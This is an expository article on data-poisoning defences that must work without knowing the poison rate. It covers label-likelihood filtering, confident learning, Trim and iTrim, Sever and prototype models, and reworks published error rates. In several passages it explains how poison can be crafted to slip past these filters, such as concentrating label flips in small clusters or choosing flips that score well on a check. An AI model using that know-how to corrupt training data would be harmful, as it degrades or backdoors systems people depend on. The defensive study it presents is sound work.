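The first model's scores have their largest gap, 0.33, between emails 1 and 2, so the filter discards only email 1. The second model trains without it and learns a better rule, which lowers the score of email 2 to 0.20. The largest gap, 0.59, is now between emails 2 and 3, so the filter discards both wrong labels. The third model's scores give the same cut, so the procedure stops with $\hat{\nu} = 20\%$.

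Step 6 has to rescore all the emails, including the discarded ones. If it rescored only the emails that were kept, each pass would find a new steepest point and discard more good emails.

The rule also discards emails even when all of them are clean. If the defender had received only emails 3 to 10, which are all clean, the largest gap in the third model's scores would be the 0.07 between emails 4 and 5. The filter would discard emails 3 and 4, a quarter of the dataset.

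### Conditions for a useful score

A neural network that trains for long enough can memorise its training set, including the wrong labels. Every likelihood then approaches 1 and the step in the curve disappears. To prevent this, Müller and colleagues use a high learning rate and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every example. Memorisation is a real risk in their experiments because, for example, their network for the digits 1 and 7 has nearly 7,900 parameters and only about a hundred examples to fit.

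Early stopping requires a way to decide when to stop. Müller and Markert used accuracy on held-out validation data, but a defender without trusted data has to hold out part of the suspect data. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a benchmark that trained about three million models, treats validation on noisy data and on clean data separately and points out that a validation set is usually small enough to check by hand. Checking it makes the stopping point more reliable, but the method then requires a trusted set.

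The score also depends on clean examples outnumbering poisoned ones, both across the whole dataset and among similar examples. Poison might make up only 5% of a dataset but outnumber the clean examples of one unusual kind of email. The model would then learn the attacker's label for that kind of email and give the few correctly labelled ones a low likelihood. An attacker can design poison to exploit this. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's loss is $-\log l_n$, so discarding examples with low likelihoods is the same as discarding those with high training losses. Koh and colleagues' attacks got past a filter of that kind.

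Rescoring also misses poison with correct labels, such as the dictionary emails, because a model that learned the right rule would predict those same labels.

Unequal class sizes also cause problems, as Müller and colleagues expect. If only 50 of 1,000 emails are spam, a model that stops training early may give every email a spam probability close to 5%. Correctly labelled spam would then look suspicious, while spam that an attacker had relabelled as legitimate would look safe. Müller and Markert compensated by giving errors on rare classes more weight during training.

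### The tests on seven small datasets

Müller and colleagues tested the defence on seven datasets with 100 to 300 clean training points each. Four consisted of two or three classes from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The other three were breast-cancer records, Spambase emails and artificial two-dimensional points. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units, and each result is an average over five runs.

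They used two attacks, one of which flipped labels at random. The other, back-gradient optimisation, starts from a genuine example with a wrong label and repeatedly shifts its features in the direction that most increases the model's validation loss. It finds that direction by tracing the training steps backwards, which requires full knowledge of the model. With 10% poisoned data, random flips lowered mean test accuracy from 0.96 to 0.90, and back-gradient optimisation lowered it to 0.88.

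The paper describes applying the defence to both attacks, but its results tables cover only back-gradient poison. In those runs, the defence raised mean accuracy from 0.89 to 0.94, recovering most of the accuracy lost to the attack. The gain was smaller on Spambase, where accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.84, against 0.88 with clean data, and test loss fell only from 0.80 to 0.79.

### What the published error rates measure

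The paper reports a mean "FPR" and "FNR" of 0.02 each. By the usual definitions, an FNR of 0.02 would mean the filter misses only 2% of the poison, which seems inconsistent with the result on Spambase.

The paper's random baseline explains the discrepancy. A filter that flags a random tenth of the data misses nine tenths of the poison, so its false-negative rate is 0.9. The paper reports 0.09, which is $0.9 \times 0.1$, the missed poison as a share of the whole training set. It also reports 0.09 for false positives, although a random filter would flag a tenth of the clean points, a false-positive rate of 0.1.

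The flagged totals confirm that the published error figures are fractions of the whole training set. On Spambase, poison makes up 0.100 of the training set and the filter misses 0.055, so it catches 0.045. Adding the 0.028 of clean data wrongly flagged gives 0.073, close to the published $\hat{\nu}$ of 0.072. If the figures were ordinary error rates, the filter would have flagged about 0.12 of the training set. The totals for the other six datasets also agree to within 0.001.

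Dividing the published false negatives by 0.1 and the false positives by 0.9 gives the rates a reader would expect.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Published FP | Published FN | Clean data lost | Poison missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 2.6% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three classes | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 1.8% | 8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0% | 4% |
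| MNIST, three digits | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 2.4% | 8% |
| MNIST, two digits | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 1.6% | 13% |
| Points in a plane | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.6% | 34% |
| Spambase | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 3.1% | 55% |
| Mean | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 1.8% | 22% |

On average, the defence misses about 22% of the poison and discards about 1.8% of the clean data. On Spambase it misses more than half the poison, and nearly 6% of the data it keeps is poison. These results are respectable for a filter that needs no trusted data, but much weaker than you would expect from an error rate of 0.02. The poison it misses may do less harm than the poison it removes, since the network already fits it reasonably well. Even so, accuracy on Spambase remained four points below its level with clean training data.

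With 5% poison, the same correction missed 16% of the poison on average and 42% on Spambase. The method did best with a small convolutional network, a type designed for images. On the four image datasets, it missed about 4% of the poison and raised mean accuracy from 0.94 to 0.98.

### The comparison with older filters

According to the abstract, the defence improves false-positive and false-negative rates over related work "by at least 50%, often more". The paper's comparison, again with 10% back-gradient poison, only partly supports this. The figures below are shares of the whole training set.

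| Filter | Mean FP | Mean FN |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' vote | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Outlier detector, distance | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| Outlier detector, local outlier factor | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Label likelihood | 0.016 | 0.022 |

Müller and colleagues used the neighbours' vote to reject points instead of relabelling them. Compared with that vote, rescoring produces about half as many false positives but about a fifth more misses, and it missed more poison on four of the seven datasets. Compared with the two outlier detectors, rescoring produces 66% and 57% fewer false positives but only 39% and 29% fewer misses. Misses do not fall by 50% in any of the three comparisons.

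The outlier detectors were also at a disadvantage because Paudice and colleagues designed them to learn from trusted data, and Müller and colleagues supplied none. This is a fair test for a defender who has no trusted data, but it gives little evidence of how the detectors perform when used as designed.

Müller and colleagues attribute their advantage to the weakness of distance measures in high dimensions. The results for the neighbours' vote don't fit that explanation very well. The vote's worst false-positive figure, 0.098, came from Spambase, which has 57 features. On the image datasets, which have 784, the figure was never above 0.025, and on the two clothing classes the vote made no errors. Overlap between spam and legitimate mail seems a more likely cause of the high Spambase figure than the number of features.

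### The estimated poison rate as a verdict

A positive estimate of the poison rate, $\hat{\nu}$, is not evidence that a dataset is poisoned, because the algorithm always finds a cut. When Müller and colleagues ran the defence on clean data, it discarded 1.9% of the points on average and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. They did not test whether $\hat{\nu}$ can be used to detect poisoning.

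A large estimate might still indicate poisoning. Across the seven datasets, the average $\hat{\nu}$ ranged from 0.9% to 2.8% on clean data and from 3.7% to 7.1% with 5% poison. A threshold of about 3.3% would separate all seven clean averages from the seven poisoned ones.

A defender has only one dataset, however, and single runs vary more than averages. In the paper, the clean estimates have a mean of 1.9% and a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, while the estimates with 5% poison have a mean of 5.7% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points. These standard deviations are roughly twice the spread of the dataset averages, so they appear to include variation between runs. A threshold of 3.6% lies about one standard deviation from each mean. If the estimates were normally distributed, it would flag roughly one clean dataset in six and pass roughly one poisoned dataset in six. With 1%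 or 2% poison, the two groups would overlap much more.

Even a reliable estimate of the share of wrong labels would not show who put them there. Müller and Markert reviewed 180 of the most suspicious images in Fashion-MNIST, with no errors added, and judged 64 to be mislabelled. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, they found only seven mislabelled images among the 150 they reviewed.

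### Models that have not seen the example

Early stopping limits memorisation only indirectly. A more direct solution is to score each example with a model that never trained on it. In cross-validation, the defender divides the data into $K$ parts, trains a model on all but one, scores the part left out, and repeats until every part has been scored.

The idea is older than most poisoning research. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) filtered training sets with cross-validated decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models. Their earlier work found that removing mislabelled examples improved accuracy when fewer than 40% of the labels were wrong. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) still applies the same principle, using three-fold cross-validation with three types of classifier. Each classifier gives an example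 the suspicion score $1 - \hat{P}(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $\hat{P}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is its estimated probability that the example's given label is correct.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, added a rule for turning these probabilities into decisions, with a separate threshold for each class. If $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$, the threshold is the average probability that the model gives them of belonging to $j$:

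$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

An example labelled $i$ counts as a probable member of class $j$ if its predicted probability for $j$ is at least the threshold $t_j$. If it passes the threshold for more than one class, it counts only toward the most probable of them. Scaling the counts to the size of each class gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.

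This rule handles unequal classes better than a single threshold does. Suppose emails labelled legitimate have an average predicted probability of 0.90 of being legitimate, and the much rarer emails labelled spam have an average of 0.40 of being spam. If an email labelled legitimate has a probability of 0.55 of being legitimate and 0.45 of being spam, a rule that picks the more probable class would accept its label. Confident learning counts it as probable spam, because 0.45 is above the spam threshold of 0.40 and 0.55 is well below the legitimate threshold of 0.90.

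Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds label errors exactly. They assume that each label flips independently, with a probability that depends only on the true class. This assumption is plausible for tired annotators, but an attacker who chooses which examples to mislabel violates it.

Another option is to train several models and compare their predictions. Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues (2022), in *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies*, trained a varied group of classifiers on different subsets of the data and used their disagreement to decide which examples to remove. They designed this method to counter an availability attack that places mislabelled examples close to selected training points, and reported that the cleaning worked with very little loss of performance. The Area Under the Margin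 method, described in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), instead uses a single model. It records at several stages of training how strongly the model favours the given label and averages the results, so a label that the model memorises only late in training still gets a low average.

This kind of voting works when little of the data is poisoned. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, explains that majority-vote defences assume the attacker's examples are too small a share of the data to change most of the votes. Splitting the data at random doesn't lower that share, since a random tenth of a dataset with 10% poison will also be about 10% poison.

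Cross-validation does not protect against coordinated poison, because it removes an example's influence on its own score but not the influence of similar examples. If an attacker adds 20 nearly identical emails with the same wrong label, each model in five-fold cross-validation trains on about 16 of them before it scores the other four, so it may well have learned the wrong label for that kind of email.

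### Systematic and planned errors

These methods do worse when the errors are harder to tell from a consistent rule. Müller and Markert flipped 3% of the labels in 29 datasets and looked at the 3% of examples their tool ranked most suspicious. On average, those examples included 68% of the flipped labels. For CIFAR-100, the figure was 67% when labels could change to any other category, but only 31% when they changed to a similar one, such as from one flower to another. For records of credit-card defaults, where the features predict the label poorly, it was 18%.

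Real mistakes can be even harder to detect. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed the labels of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, which let them compare confident learning with human judgement. They found that 11.8% of the 40,000 test labels were wrong or doubtful. To check the test labels with confident learning, they used predictions from eleven models trained on the separate training portion, with its original labels. Depending on the model, confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and found 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. Between 40% and 57% of the labels it flagged were wrong or doubtful.

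The most accurate model gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest errors, and the pattern of mistakes suggests why. Of the 3,878 documents labelled "letter" that the review moved to another category, 3,253 were really memos. A good model trained on data with that error would learn to call such memos letters, and its predictions would then match the same wrong labels in the test set. The estimate is also a poor basis for judging whether a dataset is mislabelled. When Larson and Leach repeated the exercise with corrected labels throughout, confident learning still flagged 0.9% to 3.8% of the pages, a range that includes the 2.0% it had estimated for the uncorrected data with the best model.

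An attacker can create such patterns deliberately. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack called FLIP, which changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories. FLIP installs a backdoor, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy by about three points, and its labels are chosen as carefully as an availability attack's would be.

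Dey and Islam ranked the images by the trained network's loss on the given label, which produces the same order as label likelihood. To catch 90% of the 1,500 flipped labels, a defender would have had to discard 14,382 clean images (30% of the clean data) in one version of the attack and 29,393 (61%) in another. The network had trained for 200 passes through the data without early stopping, so this does not test the full procedure of Müller and colleagues, but it does show that the score identifies flipped labels poorly once a network has fitted the poison. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data with verified examples, similarly criticizes filters that assume nothing about the data because they tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison.

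To find the source of the failure, Dey and Islam applied the same neighbour check to three sets of image features, using the version of the attack in which most of the flipped labels relabelled dogs as cats. Like Liezenga and colleagues, they measured how often a bad example outscores a clean one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The check scored 0.546 with features from the network trained on the poisoned labels, 0.995 with features from the same type of network trained on clean labels, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without these labels. The poisoned labels had distorted the features. Using DINOv2 avoids the problem without trusted labels, but this requires a suitable public model, and DINOv2 was trained on web images much like those in CIFAR-10.

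Confident learning left much of the damage in place even with better features. Dey and Islam gave it cross-validated probabilities based on DINOv2 and used it to remove 2,728 images. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.6%, compared with 92.6% for clean labels, and the backdoor still worked on 67% of the relevant test images, down from 95%. Removing the same number of images with a simpler check, which compared each image with the average of its class, raised accuracy to 92.0% and cut the backdoor's success rate to 26%. But when the attacker chose flips that would score well on that check, it caught only 1.4% of them, while the plain neighbours' vote caught 58.5%.

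## Trimming regression data when the poison rate is unknown

A regression model predicts a number, such as a house price or a drug dose. A recorded number can be wrong by any amount, whereas a classifier's training label is either right or wrong. The defender can't check the number against a majority vote of neighbouring examples or a probability from the model, as they could with a label. They can only measure the residual, the gap between the recorded value and the model's prediction.

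Training usually minimises the mean squared error, the average of the squared residuals. Squaring gives points far from the fit a lot of influence, so poisoned points can pull the model close enough that their residuals look ordinary. Discarding the worst-fitting points once may therefore remove good data and leave the poison in place.

### How Trim works

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a defence called Trim, which alternates between fitting the model and choosing which points to fit. The defender supplies $e$, a guess at the ratio of poison to clean points. In a dataset of $N$ points, $N/(1+e)$ should then be clean. Trim has four steps:

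1. Choose $N/(1+e)$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every point in the dataset, including those left out.
3. Keep the $N/(1+e)$ points with the smallest squared residuals, and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept points stops changing.

Suppose six clean points lie on the line $y = x$, at $x = 1$ to $6$, and an attacker adds poison at (3, 9) and (2, 9). The true ratio of poison to clean points is 2 to 6, so a defender who knows it sets $e = 1/3$ and keeps $8/(4/3) = 6$ points. Say the random first subset contains the clean points from 1 to 5 and the poison at (3, 9). The best-fit line for these points is $y = x + 1$. All six clean points miss it by 1, while the poison points miss it by 5 and 6. Trim keeps the six clean points, and the next fit gives $y = x$ exactly.

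With $e = 1/7$, Trim would keep seven points, including the poison at (3, 9), and the line would be about 0.85 too high on average. With $e = 1$, it would keep only four points and throw away two good ones.

Trim always stops, because no step raises the loss and there are only finitely many subsets, but it can stop with poison still in the chosen subset. For example, suppose both poison points are moved to (10, 0) and the first subset contains them and the clean points at x = 1 to 4. The fitted line is $y = 2.92 - 0.25x$. The poison points are only 0.4 below this line, while the clean points at x = 5 and 6 are 3.3 and 4.6 above it. The six points already chosen have the six smallest residuals, so Trim stops with both poison points in the subset.

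Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound, but only for the best possible choice of subset and model. It assumes that the training set has $n$ clean points and $\alpha n$ poison points, that $\alpha$ is known, and that there is no regularization. The best choice of $n$ points has a total squared error no higher than the clean points have under their own best model, because the defender could have chosen exactly the clean points. At least $(1-\alpha)n$ of the chosen points are clean, so the average squared error on those clean points is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the clean model's error, or 1.25 times when $\alpha$ is 20%. The bound does not cover the discarded clean points, which are the ones the model fits worst.

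Finding that best choice is hard. Trim is a variant of least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, warn that the common fast methods can end far from the optimum, in which case the statistical guarantees may not hold. Their exact solver came within 1% of the optimum in a minute on artificial data with 5,000 points and 20 features.

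Trim's original tests covered house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with poison making up 4% to 20% of the training set. Trim's error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. In one case, a version of the harm-based screen from the SpamBayes work left the model 18% worse than it was with no defence. But the experimenters had given Trim the exact number of poison points to remove.

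### A wrong guess

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested Trim when the poison rate is unknown. They poisoned the same three datasets with an attack that copies the features of genuine records but moves the recorded value to the opposite end of its allowed range. The ratio of poison to clean points was 4%. They then ran Trim with guesses of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%, trained models on the remaining data, and measured the error on separate test data.

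Trimming left poison in the data when the guessed rate was below 4%, and the test error stayed high. With guesses above 4%, trimming removed all the poison but also removed the genuine points that the model fits worst, which may be the only examples of an unusual kind of patient or house. The test error rose again as a result.

Statisticians who don't know how many outliers they have often trim heavily to be safe. A typical choice is to keep 75% of the points, which withstands outliers in up to 25% of the data, according to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026). If the dataset is clean, this discards a quarter of the data unnecessarily.

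Cross-validation does not help much in choosing the guess, because the held-out data may be poisoned too.

### Searching for the rate with iTrim

The training loss turns out to be more useful. On the warfarin data with 4% poison, it fell by several orders of magnitude as the guess rose from 0 to 4%, and after that it hardly moved. Müller and colleagues look for this bend in the curve, much as the label-likelihood filter looks for the steepest rise in its sorted scores. Their method, iTrim, works as follows:

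1. Choose a maximum guess $e_{\max}$ and a number of runs $r$, and space $r$ guesses evenly from 0 to $e_{\max}$.
2. Run Trim with each guess, fit the model to the points it keeps, and record the training loss $L_i$.
3. Take the smallest guess for which $|L_i - L_{i-1}| < t$, where $t$ is a threshold.
4. Return the data that Trim keeps with that guess.

Taken literally, this rule stops one step late. If 4% of the data is poisoned and the guesses are 2 percentage points apart, the loss drops sharply between 2% and 4%, and the first small change comes between 4% and 6%, so the rule selects 6%. It can never select 0% because there is no earlier guess to compare it with, so on clean data it discards at least one step's worth of good data points.

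The recommended threshold is $t = 0.001$, with features and recorded values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Müller and colleagues report that anything from 0.0001 to 0.05 works about equally well, but the upper end of that range is hard to believe. Their tests used six guesses of the poison rate, up to 14%, spaced 2.8 percentage points apart. If predictions also stay between 0 and 1, no squared residual exceeds 1, so removing another 2.8% of the points can hardly change the average squared residual by more than 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore accept the first step whatever the data contained.

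The main test covered 26 datasets, seven types of regression model and poison ratios from 0 to 10%. Trim assumed a fixed ratio of 14%, to imitate a cautious defender, and iTrim searched ratios up to the same limit. Models trained on iTrim's output had consistently lower test errors than those trained on Trim's. The advantage was largest on clean or lightly poisoned data, where the true ratio was furthest below 14%. At that setting Trim always discards 12.3% of the points, while iTrim can stop after discarding 2.7%. An average run took 1.6 minutes.

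The comparison shows that searching for the poison rate works better than guessing it badly. It is weaker evidence that the search would find other kinds of poison, because this attack produced enormous residuals by moving values all the way across their range. Poison with moderate residuals would leave a much gentler bend.

### Warfarin doses

Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so a model that predicts doses has little room for error. The dataset used to build such models came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the records on average. Müller and colleagues added 2% poison, about as much as one contributor could have added. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the predicted and correct doses.

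| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | Poison, then iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |

The median error rose by 30%, and about a fifth fewer patients had a predicted dose within 20% of the correct one. iTrim undid nearly all of this damage.

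Huber regression hardly needed filtering against this attack because it counts large residuals in proportion to their size instead of squaring them. That protection is unreliable, however. Against the attack that Jagielski and colleagues ran on house-price data, Huber regression had more than three times the error of an undefended ridge model.

### Exchanging one unknown for another

A defender can avoid guessing the poison rate by assuming something about the clean data. Meng and colleagues, for example, apply a fixed penalty $\mu$ for each discarded point. The model then drops a point only if half its squared residual exceeds $\mu$, so the number discarded depends on the data. But choosing $\mu$ means deciding how large a clean point's residual can be.

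Some assumption of this kind may be unavoidable. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, studied the simpler task of estimating a quantity such as an average. They take a method that needs an upper limit on the share of bad data and has a known error bound for each limit. They run it with a series of limits and keep the smallest limit whose answer is compatible with those for all larger limits. The resulting error is at most about three times the bound for the true share. They left regression as an open problem.

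They also proved that no such procedure works if both the share of bad data and the natural spread of the clean data are unknown. Suppose 90% of readings are 0 and 10% are 21. The true average is 2.1 if all the readings are clean, but 0 if the 21s are poison and every clean reading is 0. No procedure can tell from the readings alone which case is true. iTrim avoids this problem by assuming that clean points, unlike poison, change the loss by less than $t$ per step.

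*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) proposes another alternative, BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which attaches a standard deviation to each prediction, and rejects points that lie too many standard deviations from their predictions. The defender needs neither a poison rate nor a trusted set, but has to choose the permitted number of standard deviations in advance. In an artificial example, BayesClean still worked when 30% of the data was poison, while Trim began to miss poison above about 24%, even though Trim was given the number of poison points. At that level, the poison had pulled the model so far that clean points could have larger residuals than poison points.

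On four real datasets, BayesClean beat most other defences when the poison rate exceeded 20% to 30%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that when attacks were designed to be inconspicuous, several existing defences, including Trim, could leave the model performing worse than it would with no defence.

### Filtering on gradients with Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced a filter that works for regression, classification and, in principle, any model trained by reducing a loss. The filter uses the gradient of each point's loss, which measures how that loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The gradient therefore shows how strongly the point pulls on the model, and in which direction. In linear regression, it is the residual multiplied by the features, so a point with a modest residual but extreme features can still pull strongly.

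When training ends, the pulls roughly cancel out. Poison can only have shifted the model if its points pull together in some direction against the clean data. Sever looks for that direction:

1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Compute each point's gradient $g_i$ and subtract the average gradient $\bar{g}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these differences vary most, using a singular value decomposition.
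4. Score each point by $\tau_i = \left((g_i - \bar{g}) \cdot v\right)^2$.
5. If the scores are too large overall, remove some of the highest-scoring points and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Sever's guarantee covers an adversary who inspects the clean data and replaces any fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. It assumes that, whatever the model's parameters, the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and an average within $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the true average over all possible data. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns parameters at which no small adjustment reduces the true loss at a rate above $\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, where $\gamma$ allows for imperfect training and $O$ hides a constant factor. The bound does not depend on the number of features, which is a major advantage over distance filters.

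If the loss is convex, every local minimum is a global minimum, so the model's true loss is also close to the lowest achievable. A neural network's loss is not convex, so Sever may return parameters that satisfy the guarantee but still perform poorly.

This version of Sever needs $\sigma$ but not the poison rate. But Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version that removes a fixed share of points in each round, and they set that share from the true amount of poison. On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% poison, the simpler version's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other filters and 1.23 on clean data.

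Sever was also tested with a linear classifier on the Enron emails, using the attack of Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error was 7.3%, while the other methods' worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Some poison points were classified correctly at first, so they had a gradient of zero and Sever could not detect them until it had removed other poison points. A third round of filtering reduced the error on the six most damaging attacks to at most 7.4%, but a defender would have to know that two rounds were not enough.

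A stopping rule based on the spread of the data could make the guessed poison rate less important. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested methods for estimating averages, the task on which Sever's filter is based. With 20% of the data corrupted, most methods gave nearly the same error for any guess from 1% to 46%. Some remove points until the spread of the remaining data is acceptable, so a low guess only adds more rounds of removal.

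To use such a rule, the defender still has to know what spread is normal. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary strongly in a few directions, so the defender has to set $\sigma$ high, which weakens the guarantee in every direction.

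## Finding flipped clusters with labelled prototypes

Trim and Sever rely on clean points outnumbering poisoned ones. An attacker can flip most of the labels in one small group of similar examples, so that poisoned points are the majority in that group but not in the whole dataset. Label likelihood and the neighbours' vote then both favour the wrong labels.

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack of this kind and a defence against it. The defence can remove a whole cluster of examples at once and needs a small set of examples with verified labels.

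### A classifier made of a few labelled points

The attack and the defence both use a synthetic reduced nearest neighbour model. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier stores the entire training set and gives a new input the label of the closest stored example. The reduced version stores only $K$ labelled points, called centroids or prototypes. These points are synthetic because training can place them anywhere, not just on real examples.

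If centroid $j$ has position $c_j$ and label $\hat{y}_j$, the model's prediction for an input $x$ is

$$\text{NN}(x) = \hat{y}_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j \|x - c_j\|_2$$

Training looks for the positions and labels that misclassify the fewest training examples. The procedure resembles k-means, a standard method that divides data into $K$ clusters, except that k-means ignores labels.

Once the centroids' positions are fixed, each training example belongs to the cluster of its nearest centroid, and the best label for a centroid is the most common label in its cluster. The model is therefore $K$ separate majority votes, so the effect of a given set of flipped labels is easy to work out.

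### What 52 flipped labels can do

Suppose that 200 emails form three clusters, each with its own centroid, and that every email in a cluster has the same true label.

| Cluster | True label | Emails | Flips that change the majority | Emails misclassified per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | spam | 40 | 21 | 1.90 |
| B | legitimate | 60 | 31 | 1.94 |
| C | spam | 100 | 51 | 1.96 |

An attacker who can flip 52 labels can change the majority label in both A and B, and the model then misclassifies 100 of the 200 emails. If the same 52 flips were spread evenly across the emails, they would change about 10 labels in A, 16 in B and 26 in C. No majority would change, and the model would still classify every email correctly.

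Tavallali and colleagues' attack follows this logic. The attacker trains a prototype model on clean data, then flips just over half the labels in the clusters that need the fewest flips to change, until reaching the limit on flips. This takes little computation because the attacker trains one model instead of retraining after every flip.

They prove that, with fixed centroids, the attack causes at most two errors per flipped label. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that $a$ examples in a cluster truly have the most common label and $b$ truly have some other label. After $f$ flips, the other label has at most $b + f$ votes and the original has at least $a - f$. The other label can win only if

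$$b + f \ge a - f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a - b \le 2f$$

The model previously classified $a$ of these examples correctly and now classifies $b$ correctly, so it makes $a - b$ more errors, at most $2f$. With 5% of labels flipped, the error on the correctly labelled training set can rise by at most 10 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes this as increasing the error "up to two times for the same attack budget", which is easy to misread as saying that the test error at most doubles.

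The theorem assumes that the centroids stay fixed and that the attacker and defender both know them. In practice, the defender trains on the poisoned labels, which may move the centroids, and may use a different kind of model. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the single closest example, so if the 21 flips in cluster A are scattered at random, it will misclassify about 21 in 40 new emails of that kind. This is roughly one error per flip, which is half the bound.

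Flipping labels in one cluster may hardly change a linear classifier. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) flipped two thirds of the labels in one cluster of artificial two-dimensional points. The logistic regression boundary barely moved, because correctly labelled clusters nearby held it in place. A neural network with two layers and 300 nodes shifted its boundary to fit the flipped cluster.

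Tavallali and colleagues conclude that targeting small clusters makes better use of the attacker's budget. The table does not support this for pure clusters, because each flip does slightly more damage in a large cluster, and 51 flips in C would also cause 100 errors. Small clusters do help an attacker whose budget is small. An attacker with 25 flips could change the majority in A but not in B or C.

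### Adding a radius to each centroid

The defence gives each centroid a confidence radius, $r_j$. If an example lies further than $r_j$ from its nearest centroid, the model marks it as malicious instead of predicting a label. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, \text{NN}(x_i)) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{K} \text{cost}(S_j)$$

Here $L$ is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, and an example marked as malicious also counts as 1. The $\lambda$ term penalises large radii. $S_j$ is the cluster of examples nearest to centroid $j$, and $\text{cost}(S_j)$ measures how mixed its labels are. Minimising all this at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves one part at a time:

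1. Assign each example to its nearest centroid, and give each centroid the most common label in its cluster.
2. Move each centroid, keeping the labels and radii fixed.
3. Choose a new radius for each centroid.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until nothing improves, then remove suspicious clusters with the help of a clean validation set.

The first three steps stop after finitely many rounds, but possibly at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

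### Moving the centroids

To move centroid $j$, the algorithm checks whether each training example's given label matches the label of centroid $j$, and whether it matches the label of the nearest other centroid.

| Correct with centroid $j$ | Correct with the nearest other centroid | Effect on centroid $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | pulls it closer |
| no | yes | pushes it away |
| yes | yes | none |
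| no | no | none |

"Correct" here means that the label matches the one in the training data, whether or not that label is true. For the other centroid, the example must also lie within its radius. Let $S_j^*$ be the set of examples that pull and $S_j^{c*}$ the set that push. Counting errors directly gives no gradient to follow, so Tavallali and colleagues minimise a smoother substitute, or surrogate loss:

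$$\sum_{i \in S_j^*} \min(r_{ij}, r_j) + \sum_{i \in S_j^{c*}} \max(0,\; \mu\, r_{ij'} - r_{ij})$$

In this formula, $r_{ij}$ is the distance from example $i$ to centroid $j$, and $r_{ij'}$ is its distance to the nearest other centroid. The second sum penalises centroid $j$ for coming too close to examples that another centroid classifies correctly. The algorithm raises $\mu$ from 0 to 1, uses gradient descent to find a centroid position for each value, and keeps the position with the fewest actual errors.

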